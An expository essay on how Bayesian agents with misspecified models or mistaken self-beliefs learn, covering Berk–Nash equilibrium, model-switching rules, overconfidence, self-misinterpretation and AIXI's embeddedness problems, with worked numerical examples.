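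A misspecified agent gives the truth a prior of zero, so no evidence can lead it to the truth. Its credences still have to add up to 1, so evidence moves them towards whichever false hypothesis predicts the data best.

### The least bad hypothesis

Suppose voyages to the African market make a profit 60 per cent of the time. The trader still considers only two hypotheses: T, under which the figure is 90 per cent, and M, under which it is 10 per cent. She again starts with a credence of 5 per cent in T, but this time she sails every season. After twenty voyages, she has made twelve profits and eight losses. Each of the four extra profits multiplies the odds of T to M by nine, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 6,561:19 and her credence in T reaches 99.7 per cent. Further voyages will make her even surer of T, although its figure is 30 percentage points too high.

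This can cost her money. If a profitable voyage earns 1.5, a losing one earns nothing and a season at home earns 1, she expects 1.35 per voyage but averages only 0.9. She keeps sailing even though she would earn more at home, and every voyage tests T against M.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis h predicts. For each possible result, one takes the logarithm of its true probability divided by the probability h gave it, and then averages these logarithms using the true probabilities as weights:

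D(h) = Σ P(result) × ln[ P(result) / P_h(result) ]

The divergence is zero if h gives every result its true probability, and positive otherwise. For the trader's two hypotheses it is

D(T) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31

D(M) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.75

The divergence is the average rate at which a hypothesis's log odds against the truth would fall if the truth were among the hypotheses. M's would fall by 0.44 more per voyage than T's, so each voyage multiplies the odds of T over M by e^0.44, or about 1.55, on a geometric average.

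Berk proved the general result in 1966 for an observer who does not influence the data. As Fudenberg and colleagues state it in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, the posterior concentrates, with probability 1, on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. If the observer has finitely many hypotheses and one is closer to the truth than all the others, she becomes certain of it.

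If two false hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, a Bayesian agent may never settle on one. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) gives the example of an urn with four white balls, one red and one blue. A player wrongly believes that at most half the balls share a colour. Two of the compositions she considers possible fit best: three white, two blue and one red, or three white, one blue and two red. If she puts each ball back after drawing it, each blue ball doubles the odds of the first composition to the second, each red ball halves them, and a white ball leaves them unchanged. After 300 draws, one colour will often lead the other by ten, which makes the odds about 1,000:1. The lead will keep switching between red and blue, so she will be nearly certain of each false composition in turn.

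Even when a single hypothesis fits best, Berk's result describes where certain beliefs end up, not whether an agent should hold them. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) find that, in a class of linear estimation problems, small changes in the prior can prevent a Bayesian's beliefs from concentrating on the best-fitting false value.

### When the best fit depends on the action

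An agent's actions influence its data, so they also influence which false hypothesis fits best. That hypothesis in turn influences the next action. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the points where this process can come to rest. A way of acting is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

1. The agent's actions maximise its expected immediate reward, given the belief.
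2. The belief gives probability 1 to the hypotheses that best fit the data those actions produce.

An agent may mix several actions. Esponda and Pouzo therefore measure fit by averaging the divergence for each action x, weighted by the share of the time σ(x) that the agent chooses it:

K(σ, h) = Σ σ(x) × D(h, given x)

An action the agent never takes has zero weight in the fit, so the agent can be wrong about it by any amount without making the fit worse. The trader at home is a special case in which the divergence is zero.

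Esponda and Pouzo's main example is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and has no costs. He sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, and sales vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. He believes that average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, which are both outside the ranges he considers possible.

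If he always charges 2, the line that best fits his sales has a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts the 34 units correctly, but it predicts 10 units at a price of 10, which would bring in 100 instead of 68, so he raises his price. If he always charges 10, he sells 2 units on average, and every line that fits this predicts at least 26.8 units at a price of 2. That would bring in at least 53.6 instead of 20, so he lowers his price again.

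The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is a mixture in which he charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. The best-fitting line then has a = 40 and b = 10/3, and under it the two prices look equally good:

| Price | True average sales | Sales he expects | True average revenue | Revenue he expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 33.3 | 68 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.7 | 20 | 66.7 |

If he charged 10 more often, the poor sales at that price would count for more, the best-fitting line would become steeper, and he would go back to charging 2. He tries both prices forever and never learns that one brings in more than three times as much as the other.

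Under their technical conditions, Esponda and Pouzo prove that every such problem has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to one of them. But they can guarantee convergence to any given equilibrium only for short-sighted agents whose small mistakes in choosing actions die away over time. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the definition to problems in which today's action changes the situation the agent faces tomorrow.

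An agent can also misread a test because the truth is not among its hypotheses. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent draws from the same normal distribution, so her remark has no effect. But under all her hypotheses, any change between the performances comes from her remark and some noise. Poor performances are usually followed by better ones, and good performances by worse ones. She mostly criticises the poor ones, so the hypothesis that fits best is that criticism helps and praise does harm.

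Her belief then changes her behaviour, which changes the data. Suppose her penalty for an unfair remark, such as criticising an above-average performance, is twice the performance's distance from the average. In equilibrium she criticises about 81 per cent of performances, although a fully informed instructor would criticise half. She believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.43. If she chose each remark by tossing a coin, the best-fitting hypothesis would be the correct one, that neither praise nor criticism has any effect. She has no reason to toss a coin, because she already thinks she knows what her remarks do.

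A false model can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who pays progressive taxes but believes each extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate. The constant rate that best fits her tax bills equals the average marginal rate at her level of effort. She therefore works the same amount as someone who understood the tax schedule.

### Agents that settle and agents that cycle

The definition of equilibrium does not settle whether an agent ever reaches one. In *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, Fudenberg and colleagues completely answer this question for an agent with exactly two hypotheses, both false. The agent chooses among finitely many actions and continuously observes its reward, a fixed function of the action plus normally distributed noise of known size. It plans ahead, and no two actions are equally informative about the two hypotheses.

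Their example is a seller with three prices. She thinks that her customers are either sensitive to price, in which case the low price is best, or insensitive, in which case the high price is best. With profits measured from a convenient zero point, her situation is as follows:

| Price | Profit if customers are insensitive | Profit if customers are sensitive | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
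| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

When she believes that customers are insensitive, she charges the high price and earns −1.3. This is 2.3 away from what she expected but only 1.7 from what the other hypothesis predicts, so her belief moves towards that hypothesis. Once she is convinced that customers are sensitive, she charges the low price, and the evidence moves her belief back towards thinking they are insensitive. Nyarko had found such cycles in 1991 for a short-sighted seller with only two prices.

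The middle price can end the cycle, because both hypotheses predict a profit of 0 at that price, so the seller learns nothing from charging it. A completely short-sighted seller prefers this price whenever her credence in either hypothesis is between 25 and 75 per cent. If she begins 90 per cent sure that customers are insensitive, her credence eventually falls to 75 per cent, and she then switches to the middle price and stays there.

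A patient seller never charges the middle price. She thinks finding out which hypothesis is true would let her earn 1 forever, so she keeps experimenting with the high and low prices, but no amount of data resolves the question. If a reward t periods away has a weight of e^(−rt) and σ is the size of the noise, sellers with a discount rate r below 6/σ² almost surely never settle, while less patient sellers, with a rate above it, almost surely do. With σ = 10, this threshold corresponds to a discount factor γ of about 0.94 per period.

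Patience harms this seller, although it helped the trader who had not ruled out the truth. The middle price is in fact the best of the three, and she loses an average of 1 per period forever by avoiding it.

Whether the agent's beliefs settle depends on what happens near the points where they could stop. They can stop short of certainty only where her optimal action has the same expected reward under both hypotheses, and if such a point exists, she has some chance of ending there. If the best action under a hypothesis is informative, she has some chance of becoming certain of that hypothesis exactly when the action produces data closer to it than to its rival. If she can stop in none of these ways, she cycles with probability 1; otherwise, her beliefs and actions settle with probability 1. They always settle, however patient she is, if one hypothesis fits at least as well as the other under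 every action.

### Which actions can last

A complete answer is harder to get with more than two hypotheses. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack allow any number of hypotheses but assume finitely many actions and outcomes. They also assume that the agent correctly believes outcome probabilities are fixed and depend only on its current action. Every hypothesis must be correct about which outcomes are possible, and the prior must not put too little probability near any hypothesis.

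Under these conditions, and for every discount factor, an agent can end up choosing one action for ever only if that action gives the highest immediate reward whichever of the best-fitting hypotheses the agent's belief concentrates on. Hypotheses that agree about the results of the action count as one, and the action must be best under some belief over that group. This requirement is stricter than Berk-Nash equilibrium, which requires only that the action be best under some mixture of the best-fitting hypotheses.

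The stricter test is necessary because two hypotheses can fit the data equally well. Suppose a monopolist can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, and customers' valuations are spread evenly from 3 to 7. He considers only two possibilities, that valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 8 or from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half his customers buy, while the low range predicts 37.5 per cent and the high range 62.5 per cent, so the two fit equally well. A price of 5 is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium. It is the best price under the high range, but under the low range he would prefer 4.

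At a price of 5, his odds drift up and down like those of the player with the urn. Eventually a run of refusals convinces him that the low range is right, and he cuts the price to 4. Three quarters of his customers then buy, as the high range predicts, so he becomes confident in the high range and raises the price again, and his prices never settle.

An action is safe from such drift if it is the only best choice however the agent divides its credence among the best-fitting hypotheses. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack prove that these are exactly the actions that an agent with the right starting beliefs will almost certainly keep. If the agent starts with enough of its credence close enough to the best-fitting hypotheses, the probability that it ends up choosing the action for ever can be made as close to 1 as we like.

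In general, an agent that starts with other beliefs may never reach such an action. But if the agent thinks its actions don't affect the outcome, it has some chance of settling permanently on any one of these actions, whatever credences it starts with over its hypotheses.

For example, a seller can produce 1 or 2 units, and a competitor sees her choice before producing 1 or 2 units himself. He produces 2 with probability 2/3 if she produces 1, and with probability 1/3 if she produces 2. She earns 4.5 minus their total output on each unit she sells. When she produces 1 unit, she earns 1.83 on average. She mistakenly believes that he chooses without seeing her output, so she assumes his output would stay the same if she produced 2, and calculates that she would earn 1.67. In fact he would produce less on average, and she would earn 2.33.

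She may therefore produce 1 unit forever, or she may happen to settle on 2 and do well. Either way, her forecasts of the competitor's output become exactly right for the quantity she produces.

### Whether the agent could notice

The trader cannot use Bayes' rule to question her assumptions, even when her predictions fail this often, because the rule only compares her hypotheses with each other. Under T, she had about a 1 in 2,400 chance of profiting on twelve or fewer of twenty voyages, which is a good reason to doubt T. But under M, the chance of profiting on twelve or more was less than one in ten million, so Bayes' rule made her nearly certain of T.

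She could instead check T's own predictions against what she observes. This check needs no rival hypothesis, and it will eventually expose any hypothesis that predicts the wrong frequencies of results for actions the agent keeps taking. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) similarly points out that in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, if the smallest divergence is above zero, every best-fitting hypothesis mispredicts the results of at least one action the agent takes.

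Whether an agent notices that her model is wrong depends on which results she compares with her predictions. Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist expects to earn 66.7 per period and on average he does, because the line that best fits his data makes the errors in revenue cancel. His total income will therefore never make him suspicious. But whenever he charges 10, he sells nearly five standard deviations less than he expected, and he would discover the error if he looked at those periods separately.

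The seller who cycles between high and low prices has less evidence against her hypotheses. Fudenberg and colleagues respond to the objection by pointing out that, with normally distributed noise, any series of profits is possible under either hypothesis. Cycling is improbable but doesn't contradict them, so a Bayesian need not reject them. They add that their results can also be read as predicting what an agent does before it runs a non-Bayesian test and gives up its model.

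*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) describes two models of agents that do run such tests. Cho and Kasa's agent always compares the probabilities it expected with what happened. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein's agent rejects its model if it sees something implausible, but pays attention only to data that are relevant under that model. If the instructor kept no record of which students she had praised, for instance, she would have nothing to check her belief against.

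Neither test would help the seller who ignores her competitor's reaction, because he produces 2 units two thirds of the time, as she expects.

### Switching to a rival model

Ba's own agent drops its model only for a better one. A model here is a set of hypotheses with a prior over them, such as all the straight lines the monopolist considers. The agent uses one model and keeps a rival in reserve. In each period it calculates a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the whole history under the rival divided by its probability under the current model. If the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α > 1, the agent switches to the rival, and it may later switch back by the same rule. It never experiments to compare the models.

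If the monopolist were such an agent and his rival model were the line with a = 42 and b = 4, he would eventually give up his mistaken model. At his equilibrium prices, the Bayes factor in favour of that line grows by a geometric average of about 1.7 times per period, so it eventually passes any threshold.

The seller with the competitor may keep her false model even when the rival model is completely true. Suppose her switching threshold α is 10, and her model gives a prior of 20 per cent to the hypothesis that the competitor produces 2 units two thirds of the time. As long as she produces 1 unit, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the truth. Her model therefore gives the history at least a fifth of its true probability, so the Bayes factor can never exceed 5 and she never switches. If the prior were 5 per cent, the factor would approach 20 as her other hypotheses lost probability,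 and she would switch.

Ba's main theorem is that a model can survive every rival if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that someone who used only this model would have a positive chance of reaching and never leaving. Here, a model can survive every rival if there is some prior, giving all its hypotheses positive credence, with which it has a positive chance of lasting for ever against any rival.

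The prior must be concentrated near the beliefs of that equilibrium. Ba proves that if it is too spread out, there is a rival that the agent is certain to adopt. A rival may also win by matching chance patterns in the data, but the probability that it ever becomes k times as probable as the truth is at most 1/k. If the seller gave her successful hypothesis a prior of 90 per cent, a rival would have to beat the truth by a factor of 9 before she switched. The chance of that would be at most 11 per cent as long as she kept producing 1 unit.

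Ba applies the theorem to investors. Those who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it, so they see nothing that contradicts their model and can keep it forever. Extreme optimists buy shares and gradually learn what the market is like. Extreme pessimism is therefore more likely to last than extreme optimism among investors who compare models in this way.

An agent that considers only small changes to its model can keep worse errors. The monopolist, for example, might compare his straight line only with slightly different ones. Ba shows that a model that mispredicts the results of the agent's own actions can then persist, provided, roughly, that no neighbouring model of the same kind fits those results better.

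A false model can replace a correct one. In *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”*, Ba (2025) considers a reader who chooses among news outlets with different slants. The true state of affairs is in the political middle. The reader's first model correctly describes how outlets slant their reports, but she starts out nearly certain that the state is on the left, so she reads the left-leaning outlet. It carries fewer left-leaning reports than she expects. A rival model leaves out the middle state but predicts that outlet's reports exactly. As her initial certainty approaches 100 per cent, so does the probability that she permanently adopts the false model.

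If she had kept her first model long enough, the surprising reports would have moved her towards the middle. She switches because the model's extreme prior also counts against it in the Bayes factor. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba concludes more generally that a simple false model with an entrenched prior can outlast a complex correct one.

A different switching rule would remove this penalty by judging each model only by its best-fitting hypothesis. But Ba shows in an appendix that if rivals may contain arbitrarily many hypotheses, then at any switching threshold, some rival can lead the agent to abandon any given model, even the correct one. A rival that covers every possible pattern of results will sooner or later fit the random variation in the data so well that the agent switches to it. If the rival also contains all the old model's hypotheses, its best fit can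 never be worse, so the agent never switches back.

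## Mistaken beliefs about one's own ability and motives

An agent's abilities are facts about the world, and it can misjudge them just as the trader misjudges Africa. She could sail to Africa and look at the market, but she can't observe her ability directly, because every result she gets also depends on her circumstances. A bad season may mean that she trades badly or that the market is poor, so an error in her world-model can hide an error in her self-model.

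### Overrating oneself and blaming the market

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent who is certain that its ability is higher than it really is, and who applies Bayes' rule correctly to everything else. One version of their model looks like this:

average output = ability + circumstances − (effort − circumstances)²/2

The best effort equals the circumstances, because the last term is then zero, so more effort is worthwhile when circumstances are better. Output also varies randomly around its average.

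Suppose the trader's true ability and the true state of her home market are both 0, where 0 is normal and negative numbers are worse than normal. She is certain that her ability is 0.375. She starts with the right belief about the market, so she chooses the right effort, which is 0. She expects an output of 0.375 but gets 0 on average.

Since she won't doubt her ability, she has to blame the market. She concludes that its state is −0.323, which explains most of the shortfall directly. She attributes the remaining 0.052 to having worked too hard for such a poor market. She therefore cuts her effort to −0.323. This is too low for the real market, so her output falls to −0.052 instead of the +0.052 she expected, and she blames the market again.

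If she keeps each level of effort long enough for chance to average out, and each new one for much longer than the last, her beliefs develop as follows:

| Effort | True average output | What she then believes about the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.323 |
| −0.323 | −0.052 | −0.422 |
| −0.422 | −0.089 | −0.463 |
| −0.463 | −0.107 | −0.482 |
| −0.5 (limit) | −0.125 | −0.5 |

A trader who reasoned more crudely, always assuming that her last effort had suited the market, would make successive errors of 0.375, 0.445 and 0.474, approaching the same limit of 0.5.

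More data make her belief worse because she produces the data by acting on the belief. If someone had fixed her effort at 0, her error about the market would have stopped at 0.323 and would not have reduced her output. When she can adjust her effort to what she thinks she has learned, each adjustment lowers her output, and she takes the drop as further evidence that the market is worse than she thought. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the beliefs of an agent who maximises immediate output converge to such a limit with probability 1, under some conditions on how output depends on effort, ability and circumstances.

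(Their version of this formula allows any symmetric penalty for unsuitable effort, provided that it grows by less than one unit for each extra unit of mismatch. The squared penalty meets this condition only for mismatches below 1, which covers the whole table. If the trader overrated herself by more than 0.5, the squared penalty would leave her with no stable belief, and her opinion of the market would fall without end.)

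### Why she does not find out

At the limit, the trader expects −0.125 and gets −0.125, so her forecasts are right even though her model is misspecified. She would find nothing wrong even if she compared the random variation in her output with what she expected.

She could discover her error by returning to an effort of 0. She believes this would lower her output from −0.125 to −0.25, but it would raise it to 0. Ability adds the same amount to output at every level of effort, so she could infer the state of the market from the difference in output between two levels, whatever her ability. If she had any doubt about her ability and kept varying her effort, she could learn both her ability and the state of the market. But her effort hardly varies once her belief has settled, and the early seasons that contradict that belief make up a shrinking share of her record.

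The trader's certainty about her own ability is the model's strongest assumption. Heidhues and colleagues defend it partly by citing psychologists who find that people are very reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. They also describe an agent who starts out uncertain about both its ability and its circumstances but overestimates its own contribution. If the trader unknowingly overestimated the difference between her contribution and the market's by 0.75 each season, she would come to overrate her ability by 0.375 and reach the same false belief about the market.

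A larger penalty for unsuitable effort increases the trader's error and her loss, even though it gives her more reason to get her effort right. If the penalty were a quarter larger, her final error about the market would grow from 0.5 to 0.6, and her loss per season from 0.125 to 0.225. She would lose more from each mistake, so she would have to believe in an even poorer market to explain the loss.

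Underrating oneself does less damage in this model. A trader who thinks her ability is −0.375 does better than she expected and concludes that the market is good. She then works too hard, which lowers her output and makes her less optimistic. Her error about the market settles at 0.323, and she loses 0.052 a season. If she could not change her effort, her error would settle at 0.5.

Overconfidence can also be harmless, for example when a team's output depends on a member's effort and on the team's total ability. If he overrates himself, he will underrate his colleagues by just enough to get the total right, and he will choose the right effort. But he does badly if he has to decide how much work to delegate, because that depends on how his ability compares with theirs. As casual evidence of a similar process, Heidhues and colleagues cite what Manzoni and Barsoux named the "set-up-to-fail syndrome",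 in which a disappointed manager takes closer control of a subordinate, who then loses motivation and performs worse still. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* describes a laboratory test of the theory, in which letting overconfident people experiment and gather new information did not help them, and in some cases made them more wrong.

An overconfident agent may also give up too early. Suppose the trader could leave her home market for a job worth −0.1 a season. She shouldn't, because with the right effort she could earn 0 where she is. At first she stays, since she expects to earn 0.375. Once she expects only −0.125, she leaves. She blames the market, although it is exactly as good as she first believed.

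### What a change of surroundings reveals

Leaving may be a mistake, but it is also a kind of test, because the trader's circumstances change while her ability stays the same. In *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019) study what people learn about themselves by changing their circumstances. Unlike the trader so far, their agents always assign some positive probability to the truth about their ability, however small.

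Suppose half of all ports are good for trade and half are bad. The chance that a trader makes a profit in a season depends on the port and on her skill:

| | Good port | Bad port |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled trader | 80% | 50% |
| Unskilled trader | 50% | 20% |

Two traders each start with a credence of 50 per cent that a port is good. One is sure that she has skill, and the other is sure that she has none. If they lose money in their first season, the confident trader lowers her credence to 29 per cent and the other lowers hers to 38 per cent. If they make a profit, the confident trader raises hers to 62 per cent and the other to 71 per cent. The confident trader therefore blames the port more for her failures and credits it less for her successes. Bayes' rule and her high opinion of her skill are enough to produce this pattern, which psychologists call a self-serving attribution bias and often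 explain by a wish to feel good about oneself.

The pattern can reverse when a project needs only one skilled person to succeed. If such a project fails, a manager who is sure of his own skill blames bad luck and learns almost nothing about his employee, while a manager who thinks he has no skill concludes that the employee has none either.

If the trader stays in one port for many years and makes a profit half the time, she learns that her chance of a profit there is 50 per cent, but not whether she is a skilled trader in a bad port or an unskilled one in a good port. As long as she stays, her results would be the same in either case. Since good and bad ports are equally common, her credence that she is skilled remains what it was at the start.

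If a company moved her to a new port every few seasons, her record would eventually show whether she was skilled. Over many ports, a skilled trader makes a profit 65 per cent of the time and an unskilled one 35 per cent. An unskilled trader could blame her losses at one port on bad conditions there, but she couldn't explain losses across many ports that way. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that an agent whose surroundings keep changing for reasons outside its control will learn its true ability with probability 1.

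When the trader chooses for herself whether to move, the result depends on whether she overestimates or underestimates her skill. Suppose she is unskilled but 90 per cent sure that she is skilled. In a good port, she makes a profit in her first season and a loss in her second, and decides that the port is probably bad. She puts her chance of profit at 59 per cent if she stays and 62 per cent in the next port, so she moves. She usually leaves bad ports even sooner. But a skilled trader would rarely lose so often in so many ports, so as her losses add up, she gradually becomes less sure of her skill. Once she is less than 50 per cent sure that she is skilled, a port where she makes a profit half the time no longer disappoints her, and she eventually settles in a good port, where she does as well as she can.

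Now suppose she is skilled but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that she is. In a bad port she makes a profit half the time, which is more often than she expected, and she attributes this to the port. She expects only a 38 per cent chance of profit elsewhere, so she stays for good unless early losses drive her away first. In a good port her chance would have been 80 per cent. A more confident trader can also get stuck in a bad port if early bad luck lowers her opinion of her own skill far enough.

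These figures are for a trader who cares only about her next season, but Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that the asymmetry remains for patient agents who discount the future. The asymmetry depends on the two 50 per cent figures being exactly equal. If a skilled trader in a bad port had a 55 per cent chance of profit, she would discover her skill by staying long enough in any port, and nobody would remain trapped.

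Underconfidence is therefore the more harmful error in this model, whereas overconfidence is more harmful in the earlier model by Heidhues and colleagues. Their agent is certain of its ability and has to keep working in the same circumstances. The traders in this model have some doubt about their skill and can move between ports. The overconfident ones keep moving because they hope for something better, and so they collect the evidence that corrects them. An unskilled trader who was completely certain of her skill would keep moving forever without correcting her belief.

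The trap may also help explain why researchers find so little underconfidence outside the laboratory. A person who wrongly thinks she would make a bad chief executive chooses another career, so studies of chief executives don't include her.

The trader might avoid the moves by watching how other traders do in the same port, since their results are evidence about the port. But if she is overconfident and has already concluded that the port is bad, she may dismiss their profits as luck.

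### Reading one's motives from one's actions

People can be wrong about what they want as well as about what they can do. Many are present-biased, giving future costs and benefits less weight than they would like to, and they often underestimate how strong this tendency is. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models an agent with this kind of mistaken belief about itself. The agent remembers what it did but not why, so it infers its reasons from its actions, assuming that it had the motives it believes it has.

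In an invented example, a smoker decides each day how much to smoke. The benefit varies from day to day, and each morning she gets a rough sense of it. She judges the day's benefit by giving equal weight to this signal and to the average benefit. The signals average 12, and the true average benefit is also 12. Each further cigarette is worth 1 less than the last, and each does future harm of 10. She smokes until another would not be worth it, which gives

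cigarettes = ½ × believed average benefit + ½ × today's signal − weight × 10

where the weight is how much she cares about future harm when she decides. She would like it to be 1 and believes that it is 0.9, but it is really 0.7.

At first she knows the average benefit. She expects to smoke 3 cigarettes a day but smokes 5. Later she remembers the 5 but not the morning signals. With a weight of 0.9, she would have smoked 5 only if the signals had averaged 16, so she concludes that smoking does her more good than she had thought, perhaps by helping her concentrate. Believing the average benefit is 16, she now smokes 7 a day. When she looks back on these days, a weight of 0.9 again implies signals averaging 16, so her belief does not change. Heidhues and colleagues call this stable state a self-observation equilibrium.

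Her flattering view of herself has made her smoke more. If she knew that her weight was 0.7, she would also know that the average benefit was 12, and she would smoke 5 a day instead of 7. Her motives would be no better, but she would no longer need to invent a reason for her smoking.

Heidhues and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an employer who thinks he is fair but acts on a prejudice he doesn't recognise. To explain why he keeps turning down applicants from one group, he comes to believe they are less deserving, and then treats them even worse. Making him aware of the prejudice can improve his behaviour even if the prejudice remains.

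A false self-view provably backfires in this way whenever a higher average and a higher signal push the agent's choice in the same direction, but it can help when they push in opposite directions. For example, someone who keeps putting off work may decide that he must usually be very busy. On an ordinary day he then thinks he has more time than usual, and gets a reasonable amount done.

### Correct predictions from a false self-view

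The smoker who has 7 cigarettes a day predicts her own behaviour perfectly, so she appears to know herself. But as long as the harm stays at 10, her history fits her mistaken account (a weight of 0.9 and signals averaging 16) exactly as well as the true one (a weight of 0.7 and signals averaging 12).

A change in the harm distinguishes between the two accounts. Suppose she learns that each cigarette does harm of 15. She expects to cut down to 2.5 a day but only gets down to 3.5. This is a good test of her view of herself, but she misreads it because she has never considered that her weight might be 0.7. She decides instead that smoking must be even more beneficial than she had thought, and her consumption goes back up to 4.5.

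Heidhues and colleagues find signs of this in payday loan data from Allcott and colleagues (2022). Inexperienced borrowers gave the future an estimated weight of 0.73 but thought they gave it a weight of 0.92. For experienced borrowers, both estimates were 0.86. If experience had taught people about their own impatience, the weight they thought they gave the future should have fallen to about 0.73. If they had instead kept their self-view and changed their beliefs about everything else, a researcher who assumed those other beliefs were correct would estimate both weights at about 0.92.

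The result lies between the two predictions but closer to the second. Experienced borrowers also overestimated how strongly they would respond to a reward for borrowing less, as the smoker did when the harm increased. The evidence is not decisive, because Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers may have understood their impatience all along and instead learned how costly it is to repay a loan.

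### When introspection is evidence

The smoker could try to settle the matter by looking inward. Like any other observation, what she finds is evidence about her motives only if it would probably have been different had her motives been different. Suppose she asks herself how much she cares about her future health, and answers from what she already believes about herself. If she would answer "a great deal" 95 per cent of the time whether the weight she actually gives her future health is 0.9 or 0.7, the likelihood ratio is 1, and she has only repeated the assumption she wanted to check.

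She would do better to write down each morning's signal before she smokes. After a few months the entries would average 12, whereas they would average 16 if her account of herself were right. Introspection tests her account here because it gives her the reasons she would otherwise infer from her actions.

The diary works only if she can observe the signal itself. Heidhues and colleagues also consider an agent that feels an urge to act but cannot access the reasons for it. Such a smoker would interpret each urge using her supposed weight of 0.9, so she would record 16 on an average morning. Her diary would match her self-view, and nothing she felt would contradict it, even at the moment of choice. This fits the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people often explain their mental processes with theories they already have.

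An agent can also misread the evidence its own feelings provide. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2019) consider people who mistake surprise or disappointment for a lasting taste. A traveller who expected too much of a new airline may remember disliking the flight itself. In an experiment by Haggag and colleagues, people who were thirstier when they first tried a new drink wanted it more on later occasions. They did enjoy the drink, but they should have attributed some of that enjoyment to thirst.

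The smoker's reasoning also depends on her memory of her actions, which is not always reliable. Bakó, Ertl and Kiss (2026), in *Remembering past present biases*, found that present-biased participants recalled fewer of their earlier choices than others did, and suggest that people may remember their decisions as more virtuous than they were. A smoker who remembers 3 cigarettes a day when she smoked 5 has nothing to explain, so she keeps both her view of herself and her original belief about the benefits of smoking. Counting the empty packets would correct her memory, but she might then explain the higher number in the same way as before.

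Psychologists also doubt that some people are simply good at knowing themselves. A research review led by Isabel Thielmann concluded that self-knowledge depends on the context and can change, according to the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026).

The smoker may learn more by asking what she would conclude about a stranger with the same record. Heidhues and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fedyk in which the average participant understood other people's present bias almost perfectly but was completely unaware of their own.

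## Mistaken beliefs about one's own body and actions

An agent can also be wrong about its own body and actions. The trader misjudged her skill and the smoker misjudged her motives, but both knew they had bodies and controlled their hands. An agent may not understand that its thinking depends on a machine that can break, or it may hold absurd beliefs about what would happen if it took an action it never takes.

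### An agent with no place for itself

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that describe only the world outside it. A program can describe a metal case full of wires, but none can describe that case as producing AIXI's choices, because no program can compute them. AIXI also assumes that it will keep choosing the best action whatever happens around it. The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens".

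The fault is easier to see in a milder accident that the agent survives. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would keep going back, planning each time to behave properly.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each barrel it lifts in a radioactive room, 0 for each barrel it drops there, and 0.8 each time it works in a safe room. The radiation turns half of its lifts into drops. If its history records what its arm did, every recorded lift is followed by a reward of 1 and every recorded drop by 0, exactly as its hypotheses predicted. Its posterior depends only on what followed each recorded action, so the robot never learns that it doesn't control whether it lifts or drops a barrel. It keeps expecting a reward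 of 1 per visit to the radioactive room but averages 0.5, which is less than it would get in the safe room.

If the history recorded the robot's commands instead, AIXI could learn the effect of the radiation as an ordinary fact about the room. In Wyeth and Hutter's repair for the harder case, the agent recalculates at every step what it would have chosen in the past, compares this with what its body did, and attributes any difference to its surroundings. The Alignment Forum page mentions an argument that redefining AIXI's behaviour this way may solve the anvil problem in practice.

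Other defenders of AIXI reply that it can avoid an anvil without a concept of death. They argue that, for the agent, receiving no more observations is the same as receiving blank observations with the worst possible reward forever. Some program outputs exactly that sequence, and that program is already among AIXI's hypotheses. They add that no learner knows about a danger before meeting some sign of it, and that children would also seriously hurt themselves if their parents did not watch them and small pains did not warn them.

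Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent's probabilities for what comes next may add up to less than 1, because the interaction may stop.

Rob Bensinger answered such replies in *The Problem with AIXI*, a 2014 dialogue between himself and an invented defender of AIXI. He accepts that some program prints endless blanks but argues that AIXI would never give it much weight. By the time AIXI picks up the anvil, it has had a mix of good and bad experiences, and every blank was eventually followed by something else. The simplest program that reproduces this history will continue the same pattern. A program that reproduces it and then prints blanks forever needs extra instructions, and each extra bit halves its weight. Similarly, someone who has burned herself on the toaster all morning does not conclude that the universe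 will end if she tries again.

The defender points out that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor would expect 2 and then zeros forever. Rob B answers that nobody's life looks like that sequence. He makes the same objection to adding a special symbol for death, since AIXI would never have seen the symbol before.

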